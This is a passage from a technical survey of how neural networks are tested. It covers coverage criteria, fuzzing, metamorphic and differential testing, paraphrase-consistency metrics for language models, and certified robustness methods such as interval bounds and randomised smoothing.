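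Neuron coverage treats all activations above the threshold alike. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018) note in *Testing Deep Neural Networks* that a few training inputs can be enough to reach 100% coverage. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) makes the same criticism.

K-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC) is a finer measure that divides each neuron's training range into k equal sections. Coverage is the share of all sections that the tests reach. With k = 5, the sections in the example are 0 to 0.2, 0.2 to 0.4 and so on. The tests reach two of neuron 1's sections, because 0.9 and 0.7 fall in different sections and 1.2 lies outside the range. They reach three of neuron 2's sections and two each for neurons 3 and 4. The total is 9 of 20 sections, or 45%.

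One test can reach only one section per neuron, so KMNC cannot exceed the number of tests divided by k. The limit in the example is 60%. Ma and colleagues used k = 10,000 with 5,000 ImageNet photographs, which capped the score at 50%. They measured 22.8% out of a possible 50% for ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. Test suites compared by KMNC should therefore have the same number of tests.

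Neuron boundary coverage (NBC) is the share of regions outside the neurons' training ranges that the tests reach. Each neuron has two of these regions, one below its lowest training value and one above its highest. The four neurons have eight regions, and the tests reach only one, when neuron 1 outputs 1.2, so NBC is 12.5%. Strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) counts only the four upper regions. The tests reach one of them, so SNAC is 25%.

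Ma and colleagues designed these two criteria for corner cases, since inputs similar to the training data rarely push a neuron out of its range. Some regions may be unreachable. If the four neurons use ReLU, for example, their outputs cannot fall below zero, and no test suite can raise NBC above 50%. A low NBC score can therefore be the highest possible. Unrealistic images can also produce a high score, because the criterion counts any extreme activation, whatever its cause.

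### Criteria for neurons in one layer

Top-k neuron coverage, also from Ma and colleagues, is the share of neurons that rank among the k most active in their layer for at least one test input. In the example, neuron 1 is the most active for all three photographs, so top-1 coverage is 25%. Neuron 4 ranks second for photographs 1 and 3, and neuron 2 ranks second for photograph 2, so top-2 coverage is 75%. The ranking needs no threshold or training data, but a neuron can rank second with a weak activation, as neuron 4 does with 0.45.

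A related measure, top-k neuron patterns, records which neurons are in the top k of each layer for each input and counts the distinct combinations across all layers. The example has two patterns for k = 2: neurons 1 and 4, and neurons 1 and 2. In a large network, the measure becomes almost meaningless because nearly every input can produce its own pattern. Ma and colleagues' 5,000 ImageNet photographs produced 4,999 patterns in ResNet-50, even at k = 1.

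*Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) introduced neural coverage (NLC), which uses activations as they are, without thresholds or sections. It rests on two standard statistics. The variance of a neuron is the average squared distance of its activations from their mean, so it's large when the tests produce widely spread activations. The covariance of two neurons is the average product of their distances from their means. It's positive if they tend to rise together and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls. For a layer with m neurons,

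NLC = (1/m²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(i, j)|

where cov(i, i) is the variance of neuron i. The score for the network is the sum over its layers.

In the example, neuron 1 has a mean of about 0.93 and neuron 2 a mean of about 0.33. In the second photograph, neuron 1 is 0.23 below its mean and neuron 2 is 0.32 above its mean. Over all three photographs, the covariance of the two neurons is −0.044. Adding up the absolute values of all 16 variances and covariances gives 0.317, and dividing by 16 gives an NLC of 0.020.

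A score of 0.020 is hard to judge because NLC has no maximum and so cannot be expressed as a percentage. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) add in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that the score can fall when a tester adds photographs, and that the proposed remedy makes it depend on the order of the photographs. NLC's developers wrote eight design requirements, compared NLC with earlier criteria against them, and found that only NLC met all eight.

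### Criteria that link layers

Sun and colleagues borrowed from modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a standard that NASA developed and that the aviation industry uses for its most critical software. MC/DC requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Suppose a car should brake if there is an obstacle or a red light, and the car is moving. Four tests are enough:

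| Obstacle | Red light | Moving | Brake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | yes | yes |
| no | no | yes | no |
| no | yes | yes | yes |
| no | yes | no | no |

Each row differs from the one above it in a single condition, and the decision changes every time. Covering all the combinations would take eight tests.

In the version for neural networks, each neuron is treated as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. A neuron is "on" if its weighted sum, before ReLU, is zero or more, and "off" otherwise. Sign-sign coverage is measured over pairs of neurons in adjacent layers. Two tests cover a pair if both neurons switch between on and off from one test to the other, while no other neuron in the earlier layer switches. The score is the share of pairs covered. Full sign-sign coverage guarantees full neuron coverage, because a neuron that switches must be on in one of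 the two tests.

Sun and colleagues say that a covered pair provides evidence of the earlier neuron's independent effect on the later one, but their worked example casts doubt on this. The three neurons in a layer have weighted sums of 0.4, 0 and −0.1 for one input, and −1, 2 and −1 for another. Only the first neuron switches. A neuron in the next layer falls from 0.8 to −14 and switches off, so the pair counts as covered. This later neuron's input weights are 2 for the first neuron and −7 for the second. Its sum therefore fell by only 0.8 because the first neuron switched off, and by 14 because the second neuron rose from 0 to 2. The criterion requires the other neurons in the earlier layer to stay on or off as they were, but doesn't limit how much their values change.

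Three further criteria cover changes in value as well as switches:

- In value-sign coverage, no neuron in the earlier layer switches, but a change in their values switches the later neuron.
- In sign-value coverage, the earlier neuron switches and the later one stays on or off but changes its value substantially.
- In value-value coverage, neither layer switches, but the values in both change substantially.

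The tester has to decide what "substantially" means. Sun and colleagues required the later neuron's value to at least double for sign-value coverage and to grow at least fivefold for value-value coverage, and they describe these choices as experimental.

Causal coverage is also based on connections between layers, but it uses statistics from the whole test suite instead of pairs of tests. As Ren and colleagues describe it, the method represents the network as a graph with an arrow for each connection, and the score is the share of arrows it can detect from the recorded activations alone. For example, if every test photograph gives a neuron the same activation, the method cannot detect that neuron's influence on the next layer, so the neuron's arrows remain uncovered.

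Other neurons can make this check misleading. Suppose the neurons for "red" and "octagon" always rise together in the test photographs. A later "stop" neuron may then seem to respond to red when it responds to the shape. To test the arrow from "red", the method scales down the other inputs to the "stop" neuron, especially those with the largest covariance with "red". It then recalculates the "stop" neuron's output and tests whether it still depends on "red". For Ren and colleagues' language models, causal coverage was only between about 1% and 3% before they added adversarial examples to the tests.

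### The cost on large networks

Every criterion requires the tester to run all the tests through the network once. The table shows the additional computation each criterion requires, based on Ren and colleagues' analysis.

| Criterion | Values to store | How the calculation grows |
|---|---|---|
| NC | One per neuron | Tests × neurons |
| KMNC | k + 2 per neuron | Tests × neurons × k, plus a pass over the training data |
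| NBC and SNAC | Three per neuron | Tests × neurons, plus a pass over the training data |
| NLC | The square of the layer's size, for each layer | Tests × about half that square, for each layer |
| Sign-sign coverage | One per neuron and one per connection | Tests² × neurons² |
| Causal coverage | The square of the layer's size, for selected layers | As for NLC, plus the work on each connection |

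Ma and colleagues count 94,059 neurons in ResNet-50. With 10,000 tests, NC needs about 940 million simple checks. By the formula in the table, sign-sign coverage needs about 9 × 10¹⁷, roughly a billion times as many. NLC is more practical, but its storage grows with the square of the layer's size, so a layer of 10,000 neurons requires 100 million values.

To calculate each neuron's range, a tester has to run the model on its training data, and getting that data can be harder than doing the arithmetic. The developer of a road-sign classifier has the training photographs, but an outside tester of a general language model usually doesn't have the training texts, because developers tend to keep them private.

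Path criteria record which neurons are active in each chain of neurons through consecutive layers. They soon become impossible to calculate in full. Three layers of 1,000 neurons contain a billion chains, and each chain has eight possible combinations of active and inactive neurons. Ren and colleagues left path criteria, top-k coverage and sign-sign coverage out of their experiments because they considered that all three required too much computation.

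### Neurons in a language model

Most coverage criteria come from work on image classifiers, and it isn't obvious what should count as a neuron in a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a series of blocks. In each block, an attention module combines information from different tokens, and a small feed-forward network then processes each token separately.

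Ren and colleagues count two sets of values in the attention module as neurons: the joined outputs of its parallel units, called heads, and the result after a further layer of weights. In the feed-forward network, they count the activations in the middle and the final outputs. They leave out the queries, keys and values, intermediate numbers that the attention module uses to determine which tokens to combine and what information to take from them. Including these would change the total number of neurons and therefore every coverage percentage.

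A sentence of 20 tokens also gives each neuron 20 activations. Ren and colleagues average them, much as testers of image networks often average a feature detector's outputs across all positions in an image. They argue that this reduces noise and keeps the calculation manageable. But averaging can hide a short, strong response. If a neuron outputs 6 for the word "not" and 0 for the other 19 tokens, its average is 0.3, so it counts as inactive under NC with a threshold of 0.5, even though "not" may reverse the meaning of the sentence. In a sentence of five tokens, the same response averages 1.2 and the neuron counts as active. Using the highest activation instead would fix this, but long texts would then tend to activate more neurons because each extra token is another chance for a high value.

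The threshold matters as much here as in the small example. On sets of 5,000 texts that the models classified correctly, Llama-2, a language model from Meta, had an average NC of 96.6% at a threshold of 0.25, 60.3% at 0.5 and 37.1% at 0.75. BERT, an older and much smaller model from Google, scored 100%, 99.9% and 83.0% at the same thresholds. At 0.25, NC can't help a tester choose which texts to add for BERT, because the score is at its maximum.

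### Coverage-guided fuzzing

Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of randomly altered inputs to see whether any of them cause a failure. Coverage-guided fuzzing uses a coverage score to decide which altered inputs are worth altering again. It works as a loop:

1. The fuzzer picks an input from a pool, which at first contains only the tester's own examples.
2. It changes the input at random, for instance by rotating a photograph slightly or adding noise.
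3. It runs the network on the new version and records the activations.
4. If a test oracle judges the output to be wrong, the fuzzer saves the input as a failure.
5. If the output is acceptable but the input raises coverage, the fuzzer adds it to the pool. Otherwise it discards the input.
6. It returns to the first step and continues until it runs out of time.

DeepHunter, which Xiaofei Xie and colleagues introduced in 2019, picks its inputs at random and, according to *RobOT* (2021), uses Ma and colleagues' criteria as its guide. TensorFuzz counts an input as new if its activations are far enough from those of all inputs already in the pool. One of its main uses is finding numerical errors, such as a calculation that returns "not a number", which can be recognised without labelling the input. To detect an ordinary misclassification, the fuzzer has to assume that its changes have not changed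 the correct label, so rotating a photograph too far or darkening it too much can produce a false alarm.

Unlike DeepXplore, a fuzzer can work with a single network and doesn't need gradients. But it may need many random attempts to activate a neuron that gradient ascent could target directly. The same loop works for other kinds of model. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) cites fuzzers for models of program code and for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

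The choice of criterion determines which inputs a fuzzer keeps. Suppose a fuzzer starts with the three photographs from the example and alters one to produce a version with activations of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.45. No new neuron exceeds the threshold of 0.5, so a fuzzer guided by NC discards this version. But neuron 1's activation of 0.5 falls in a section it had not reached, which raises KMNC from 45% to 50%, so a fuzzer guided by KMNC keeps the version and alters it further.

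## How behavioural consistency is measured

Neuron coverage can lead a tester to new inputs, but it can't show whether the model's answers to them are wrong. Consistency checks can reveal some wrong answers by comparing answers with one another instead of with a label. The tester can compare one model's answers to an input and a changed version of it, or compare different models' answers to the same input.

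### Metamorphic relations

Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed the first approach for ordinary software. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. If it returns a route of length 34 from point c to point a, checking that no shorter route exists is difficult in a large network. But if every link works in both directions, the tester can swap the two points and run the program again, which should also give a length of 34. If the route passes through b, the shortest distances from c to b and from b to a should also add up to 34. Any mismatch proves that the program has made an error, even though the tester doesn't know the right answer. Matching results don't prove that the answer is right, because the runs may contain the same error.

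Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, writes a metamorphic relation as Rᵢ ⇒ Rₒ, meaning that if two inputs satisfy Rᵢ, their outputs must satisfy Rₒ. The tester changes a source input to create a follow-up input, runs the model on both and checks whether the outputs satisfy Rₒ. Once written, a relation can be reused across many inputs, so 10,000 unlabelled photographs of road signs and five levels of brightness provide 50,000 tests. Terragni's group reviewed 1,024 papers and collected 191 such relations for language tasks.

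Most of these rules are of three kinds:

- Invariance means that the output should stay the same. A paraphrased question should get the same answer.
- A directional relation says which way the output may move. A stronger complaint should not get a higher sentiment score, the number a model gives for how positive a text is.
- A known transformation specifies the new output exactly. *DeepRoad* (2018) gives the sine function as an example: sin(−x) must equal −sin(x).

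For a steering network, one known transformation might be that mirroring a photograph of an empty road reverses the steering angle, so 5 degrees left becomes 5 degrees right. This rule can catch errors that invariance tests miss. For example, a network that always steers 5 degrees left passes every invariance test but fails the mirror test. However, mirroring a road with traffic also moves the oncoming cars to the other side, which may itself change the correct angle.

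### DeepTest's altered road images

*DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) applied metamorphic relations to three steering networks from a public competition run by Udacity, an online education company. Its program alters road photographs by changing the brightness or contrast, by shifting, scaling, shearing, rotating or blurring the image, or by adding fog or rain. It combines these changes and keeps the combinations that raise neuron coverage. The steering angle for an altered photograph should be about the same as for the original.

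The difficulty is defining "about the same". Requiring identical angles would produce many false alarms, because a car can safely steer at slightly different angles on the same road. A loose rule would miss real errors. Tian and colleagues settled on

(θ_label − θ_altered)² ≤ λ · MSE

where θ_label is the human driver's angle for the original photograph, θ_altered is the network's angle for the altered one, and MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original photographs. The tester chooses λ. Because the formula includes the human angle, DeepTest still needs labels, but one label serves for every altered version of a photograph.

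The choice of λ greatly affects the number of reported violations. The networks output angles on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 stands for 25 degrees. If a network's mean squared error on this scale is 0.06 and λ is 5, an altered photograph breaks the rule only when the squared error exceeds 0.30, which corresponds to an error of about 0.55, or almost 14 degrees. In one setting, raising λ from 1 to 5 reduced the number of reported violations from 23,391 to 330 for the same networks.

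Tian and colleagues also left out any simple change that raised a network's average error by more than a set amount, because some changes, such as large rotations, can alter the correct steering angle. But a change that doesn't alter the correct angle also raises the average error if it makes the network fail on most photographs, so this filter can remove some of the most serious failures.

### CheckList's three test types

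In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) adapted these ideas to language models in a method called CheckList. The tester fills in a grid with a row for each ability, such as handling negation, names or typing errors, and a column for each of three types of test. The table shows an example of each type for a model that rates the sentiment of messages to airlines.

| Test type | Example | Expected result | Needs a label? |
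|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | "The food is not poor." | Positive or neutral | Yes |
| Invariance | Replace "Cuba" with "Canada" | Same sentiment | No |
| Directional expectation | Add "You are lame." | Sentiment does not become more positive | No |

Invariance and directional tests check pairs of outputs instead of correctness. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025), which adapts CheckList's changes to large language models, describes the method as a whole this way, but minimum functionality tests do check correctness, using small labelled test sets. Templates make these sets easy to label. For example, the template "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" with five negations, ten verbs and 20 nouns produces 1,000 sentences, and the tester knows in advance that all of them are negative.

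Directional tests need a tolerance, as DeepTest does. Ribeiro and colleagues counted a failure only if the sentiment score moved the wrong way by more than 0.1, so a complaint still passes if adding an insult raises its score from 0.20 to 0.28. Some of their tests require a particular answer. If two questions about the population of England are duplicates, replacing "England" with "Turkey" in only one should change the model's answer to "not duplicates". Others check that several answers are logically consistent, so if question a duplicates both b and c, b must duplicate c.

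### Differential testing

Differential testing gives the same input to several systems built for the same task and treats disagreement between their outputs as a sign of error. Engineers used it on C compilers in the 1990s, and DeepXplore applies it to neural networks. *Retromorphic Testing* (2023) describes differential and metamorphic testing as the two most influential ways to get a partial oracle.

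When two classifiers disagree about a road sign, at least one is wrong, but in tasks such as translation, two different outputs can both be acceptable. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) therefore treats disagreement only as a reason to look more closely. It treats agreement as weak evidence of correctness, because models share training data. In one of its projects, the developers tried a second model only to save money. That model disagreed with the first on one item, which exposed a wrong translation that had passed the existing checks.

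Comparing only final answers ignores how strongly the models disagree. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures this with cross-model perplexity. One language model writes an answer of T tokens, and a second calculates the probability pₜ that it would have given to each token:

CMP = exp(−(1/T) · Σₜ ln pₜ)

If the second model gives the two tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, CMP is about 1.2. If it gives them 0.5 and 0.02, CMP is 10. The check takes little compute because the second model doesn't have to write an answer, but the tester needs access to that model's token probabilities. A correct answer in unusual words can also get a high CMP, because the formula measures how likely the wording is as well as the content.

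### Repeated sampling measures something else

A language model can also give different answers to the same prompt. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and many systems then draw one at random according to these probabilities. Asking the same question five times measures this randomness, but not how the model responds to other wordings.

Random sampling can make a model's answers disagree even when rewording the question has no effect. If a model gives answer A a probability of 0.6 and answer B 0.4 for every wording, five random draws all agree only about 9% of the time. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, returns A every time. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (Flouro and Chadwick, 2026) therefore requires greedy decoding when a tester compares paraphrases, so that any remaining disagreement comes from the wording.

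However, greedy decoding can exaggerate a small effect. If A's probability falls from 0.51 for one paraphrase to 0.49 for another, the answer switches from A to B although the probabilities have hardly changed. Over many random samples, A would be chosen about half the time for both paraphrases.

Testers can use the same formula to measure different kinds of variation. They often use pairwise agreement to score consistency across paraphrases, but *Evaluating Consistencies in LLM responses through a Semantic Clustering of Question Answering* (2024) calculates it from several answers to a single question. A consistency score is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also reports what changed between the answers and how the model chose its tokens.

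### Scores for a set of paraphrases

Flouro and Chadwick define paraphrase consistency, PC@k, as the share of k paraphrases that get the most common answer. With aᵢ for the answer to paraphrase i,

PC@k = (1/k) · maxₐ |{i : aᵢ = a}|

They call its average over all the questions in a dataset semantic stability. Pairwise agreement is the share of all pairs of answers that match:

pairwise agreement = (number of matching pairs) / (k(k − 1)/2)

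*Agent Identity Evals* (Perrier and Bennett, 2025) uses this formula and counts two answers as matching if the distance between them is below a threshold.

Suppose a model answers five paraphrases with A, A, A, B and A. Four of the five answers are A, so PC@5 is 0.8. The five answers form ten pairs, six of which match, so pairwise agreement is 0.6. If the correct answer is B, the model is fairly consistent but its accuracy is only 0.2.

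Pairwise agreement takes account of how the minority answers are spread. The answers A, A, A, B, B and A, A, A, B, C both have a PC@5 of 0.6, but their pairwise agreement is 0.4 and 0.3 respectively. The minimum PC@k also depends on the test. With five paraphrases, it is 0.2 on open questions and 0.6 on yes-or-no questions. A model that answers yes or no at random with equal probability has an average PC@5 of about 0.69, which could seem good next to a score from open questions.

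For accuracy, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, define several scores over N questions, each with k wordings including the original. With cᵢⱼ equal to 1 if the answer to wording j of question i is correct and 0 otherwise, the two most useful are

average accuracy = (1/N) · Σᵢ (1/k) · Σⱼ cᵢⱼ

worst-case accuracy = (1/N) · Σᵢ minⱼ cᵢⱼ

A question counts towards worst-case accuracy only if the model answers every wording of it correctly. The following invented results show how much the scores can differ.

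| Question | Correct answer | Model's answers | PC@5 | Pairwise agreement | Accuracy | All correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A, A, A, B, A | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | No |
| 2 | B | A, A, A, B, A | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | No |
| 3 | A | A, A, A, A, A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Yes |
| 4 | B | A, A, A, A, A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | No |
| Average | | | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 25% |

Semantic stability is 0.9, average accuracy is 50% and worst-case accuracy is 25%. Questions 3 and 4 have the same consistency scores, although the model is always right on one and always wrong on the other. Flouro and Chadwick found a real case of high consistency on a wrong answer when they tested their method for compressing language models. When asked for the largest planet in ten different wordings, the original model gave scattered answers, including Jupiter, and had a PC@10 of 0.2. The compressed model answered "the sun"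 six times and scored 0.6.

Average accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers. Faghih and colleagues found that a small model correctly answered 16.9% of one set of factual questions, whether they used the original wording or the majority answer over all wordings. But the grade of the original answer differed from the majority grade for 23% of the questions, and the gains and losses cancelled out.

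For that comparison, Faghih and colleagues graded each answer to the factual questions as correct, incorrect or not attempted, then measured agreement between the grades rather than the answers. A model that names Saturn, Neptune and Uranus as the largest planet in response to three paraphrases is perfectly consistent by their measure, because all three answers are incorrect, but its PC@3 is 0.33.

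Measured worst-case accuracy, like robust accuracy, is only an upper limit on the true value, and it tends to fall as the tester adds paraphrases. If a model answers each wording correctly with probability 0.95, independently of the others, its worst-case accuracy is 77% with five wordings and 36% with 20. Two models' scores are comparable only if both were tested on the same paraphrases.

The paraphrases must also keep the meaning of the question. Faghih and colleagues had a language model write them, discarded those that shared 80% or more of their words with the original, and used two other checks to remove any that asked for different information. Human annotators then reviewed about 1,250 pairs of questions, and 92% to 98% of their judgements, depending on the dataset, confirmed that both questions asked the same thing. Even a few faulty paraphrases matter for worst-case accuracy, because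 if 5% changed the question, about 40% of sets of ten would contain at least one.

### Comparing answers in free text

All these scores assume that the tester can tell whether two answers are the same. This is trivial for road signs, but for free text the score depends on how the tester compares answers. Suppose a model answers five paraphrases of "When did the bridge open?" with "1932", "1932", "In 1932", "March 1932" and "1932". An exact string match finds three identical answers, so PC@5 is 0.6. Ignoring the word "in" raises it to 0.8, and also accepting "March 1932" raises it to 1.0.

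String matching takes little compute and is easy to repeat. It works well for numbers and multiple-choice letters once the tester has put them in a standard form, such as 0.25 for 1/4. It usually errs by treating equivalent answers as different, as *Anchor and Check* (2026) notes for short factual answers. It can also treat different answers as equivalent. If a paraphrase lists the options in a different order, two answers of "the first one" match but refer to different options.

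Embedding similarity allows for different wording. A separate model turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the tester calculates the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. As with word vectors, opposites can end up close together, so "the drug is safe for children" and "the drug is not safe for children" may count as a match. The tester also has to choose a threshold, and one that suits single words may be wrong for paragraphs. Terragni's group used a similarity score of this kind and acknowledges that the score becomes part of the test oracle.

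*Cleanse* (2025) avoids a similarity threshold by grouping answers with the same meaning, then dividing the total similarity within groups by the total over all pairs. Suppose four of five answers form one group, with a similarity of 0.9 for each pair within the group and 0.5 for each remaining pair. The score is 5.4/7.4, or 0.73. If the fifth answer contradicts the others in nearly the same words, so that its similarity to each of them is 0.85, the score falls only to 0.61.

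An entailment model does the grouping. It classifies whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Two answers count as equivalent if each follows from the other. "The bridge opened in March 1932" implies that it opened in 1932, but the reverse is false, so these two answers go into different groups. The program compares each new answer with the existing groups and starts a new group if none fits. The tester can then calculate PC@k from the group sizes, or an entropy, as *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes:

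H = −Σₘ (nₘ/k) · ln(nₘ/k)

where nₘ is the number of answers in group m. H is zero if all the answers fall into one group, 0.50 for a split of four to one, and 1.61 if five answers all differ. *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models* (2023) uses an entropy of this kind as a measure of consistency.

Entailment models make errors in both directions. *Anchor and Check* audited 200 pairs of short answers that such a model had grouped together and found that 8% clearly did not belong together. Long answers tend to cause false disagreement because each usually includes details that the other lacks. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) had this problem with written crisis plans. A looser rule, which required entailment in only one direction and no contradiction, did not solve it, because some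 pairs of plans neither implied nor contradicted each other and were still put in separate groups.

The remaining option is to ask a language model whether two answers mean the same. The tester can specify what matters, for example that the year must match but the month is optional. The model can still overlook a small factual difference between two fluent answers, and its verdict may depend on how the instruction is worded. It is also not clearly more accurate than methods that need less computation. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared automatic groupings with human ones in two sets of results. An entailment model agreed with people on 85% and 89% of pairs, a language model on 84% and 80%, and an embedding-based method on 82% and 79%. With error rates of 11% to 21% per pair, a small difference in consistency between two models may be due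 to the comparison method rather than the models.

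## What can be proved about a model or a test suite

A robustness certificate proves, for one input, that no change within the budget alters the model's answer, which an unsuccessful attack does not prove. Mathematics can also show whether a coverage score behaves sensibly as a test suite grows, and how low a model's failure rate must be if it passes every test.

### Bound propagation and exact verification

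Interval bound propagation runs the network's calculation with ranges instead of single numbers. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) describes how the program starts with the lowest and highest value each pixel can take within the budget, then calculates the lowest and highest output of every neuron, layer by layer. For example, a neuron might have weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −0.3. If its first input lies between 0.7 and 0.9 and its second between 0.4 and 0.6, its sum is at least 2 × 0.7 − 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.5 and at most 2 × 0.9 − 0.4 − 0.3 = 1.1. At the last layer, the program compares the ranges of the classes. If "stop" scores at least 4.1 and no other sign can score more than 3.8, the answer is "stop" for every permitted change.

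The ranges always contain the true values, but they are often too wide, because the method ignores how neurons' values depend on each other. Suppose two neurons pass on the same pixel value, somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and a third subtracts one from the other. The result is always zero, but the calculated range is −0.2 to 0.2. These errors build up from layer to layer, so the program can fail to certify an image on which the network is robust.

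Exact verification removes the slack by splitting the problem into cases. A ReLU neuron whose sum could be either positive or negative gives two cases, one with the neuron on and one with it off. Once every neuron is fixed as on or off, the network is linear and a standard solver can find its lowest score for "stop". But 40 undecided neurons can produce about a trillion cases. Modern verifiers reduce this problem, but don't remove it, by using bounds that are faster to compute to rule out many cases early. According to *Lipschitz Thinking*, exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast on all large networks.

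A Lipschitz bound takes far less computation. The Lipschitz constant L of a network is the largest possible ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input. For L2 changes, the certified radius, meaning the size of change below which the answer cannot change, is

radius = (highest raw score − second-highest raw score) / (L · √2)

With L = 1 and raw scores of 7.2 for "stop" and 5.9 for "yield", the radius is 0.92. If L is known, the tester needs to run the network only once. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives a safe value for L, but it is usually too large to be useful. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give L = 1,024 and shrink the radius to less than 0.001. Designers therefore build networks in which every layer has a constant of at most 1, and train them to keep the two highest scores far apart.

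In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled such networks to between one and two billion parameters on ImageNet. Transformers are harder to handle this way because a standard attention module has no finite Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz Thinking* reports no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, the older type of image network.

### Randomised smoothing

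Randomised smoothing works with any network because it uses only the network's answers. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of a photograph, adds random noise to each, runs the original network on all of them and returns the most common answer. The noise is Gaussian, so the amount added to each colour value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let pA be the probability that the network gives the most common answer to a noisy copy, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change with an L2 size below R can alter the smoothed classifier's answer, where

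R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area to its left. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the network classifies 90% of the noisy copies as "stop" and the other 10% as "yield". Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. That is slightly more than the usual L2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10.

The proof considers the worst network that could have produced these votes. Changing the photograph by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The shift does most damage if all the "yield" answers lie on the side towards which the cloud moves, behind a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For 10% of the cloud to lie behind this boundary, the boundary must be σ · Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 0.64 from the original photograph. After the shift, the share of "stop" answers is

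Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ)

where Φ turns a point on the curve back into a share. A shift of 0.3 lowers the share from 90% to about 75%, and "stop" keeps its majority until the shift reaches 0.64. Any other network with the same votes does at least as well. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the formula cannot be improved without further information, because for any larger change some network with the same votes would give a different answer.

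In practice, nobody can calculate pA exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They guess the most common answer from 100 noisy copies, then count how often it occurs in another 100,000. They use the count to calculate a lower limit for pA that holds with 99.9% confidence, and cautiously set pB to one minus that limit. If 90,000 copies get the answer "stop", the limit is about 0.897 and the radius falls slightly, to 0.63. If the limit is not above 0.5, the program abstains.

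Each certificate therefore has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, which means up to ten expected errors in 10,000 certificates. The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the lower bound on pA is only 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, so R cannot exceed 3.8σ.

Certifying one CIFAR-10 photograph took 15 seconds on an Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, and one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds. More noise allows larger radii but makes the photographs harder to recognise. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of photographs at a radius of 0.5, using a smoothed classifier with 67% clean accuracy. At a radius of 3.0 they certified 12%, using one with 44% clean accuracy.

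Smoothing certificates also tend to understate robustness, because the proof assumes the worst network that fits the votes, and real networks are rarely that bad. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes a test on CIFAR-10 that added an estimate of the network's Lipschitz constant to the calculation. This moved certified accuracy closer to accuracy under PGD. Because the constant was only an estimate, the result explains the gap but does not guarantee robustness.

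### Certified and attacked accuracy on the same photographs

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and for which a program can prove that no permitted change alters the answer. It is a lower limit on robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper limit. Melis and colleagues measured both on CIFAR-10 for two networks of the same design, allowing each colour value to change by up to 8/255. They trained the "teacher" against attacks, then trained the "student" on the teacher's outputs while also keeping the student's interval bounds narrow.

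| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | About 0% |
| Student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The student's true robust accuracy on these photographs lies within a range of less than one percentage point. The teacher's could be anywhere between roughly zero and 42%, because the verifier failed to prove the teacher robust on any of the first ten photographs within a limit of 1,000 seconds. This failure is weak evidence about the teacher's actual robustness, which may well be greater than the student's. The student also misreads almost 20 percentage points more of the unaltered photographs than the teacher does, which is a serious drawback for a car maker.

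The loss of accuracy is lower at a smaller budget of 2/255. The student had a clean accuracy of 79.21%, an accuracy under attack of 68.39% and a certified accuracy of 65.08%. The teacher had a clean accuracy of 88.67% and an accuracy under attack of 72.41%.

The best certified result that Melis and colleagues list at 8/255 is 40.39%, from SortNet, a network designed to have a Lipschitz constant of 1. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) also puts Lipschitz-based methods ahead at this budget. The leading model in Bunzel's comparison scores 75.28% under AutoAttack. This gap of about 35 points has at least two causes. Networks that are easy to certify are usually less accurate, and verifiers fail to prove some of the robustness that other networks have. Nobody can yet say how much each cause contributes, because current verifiers cannot compute a certified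 score for the leading model in a reasonable time.

### Changes outside the certificate

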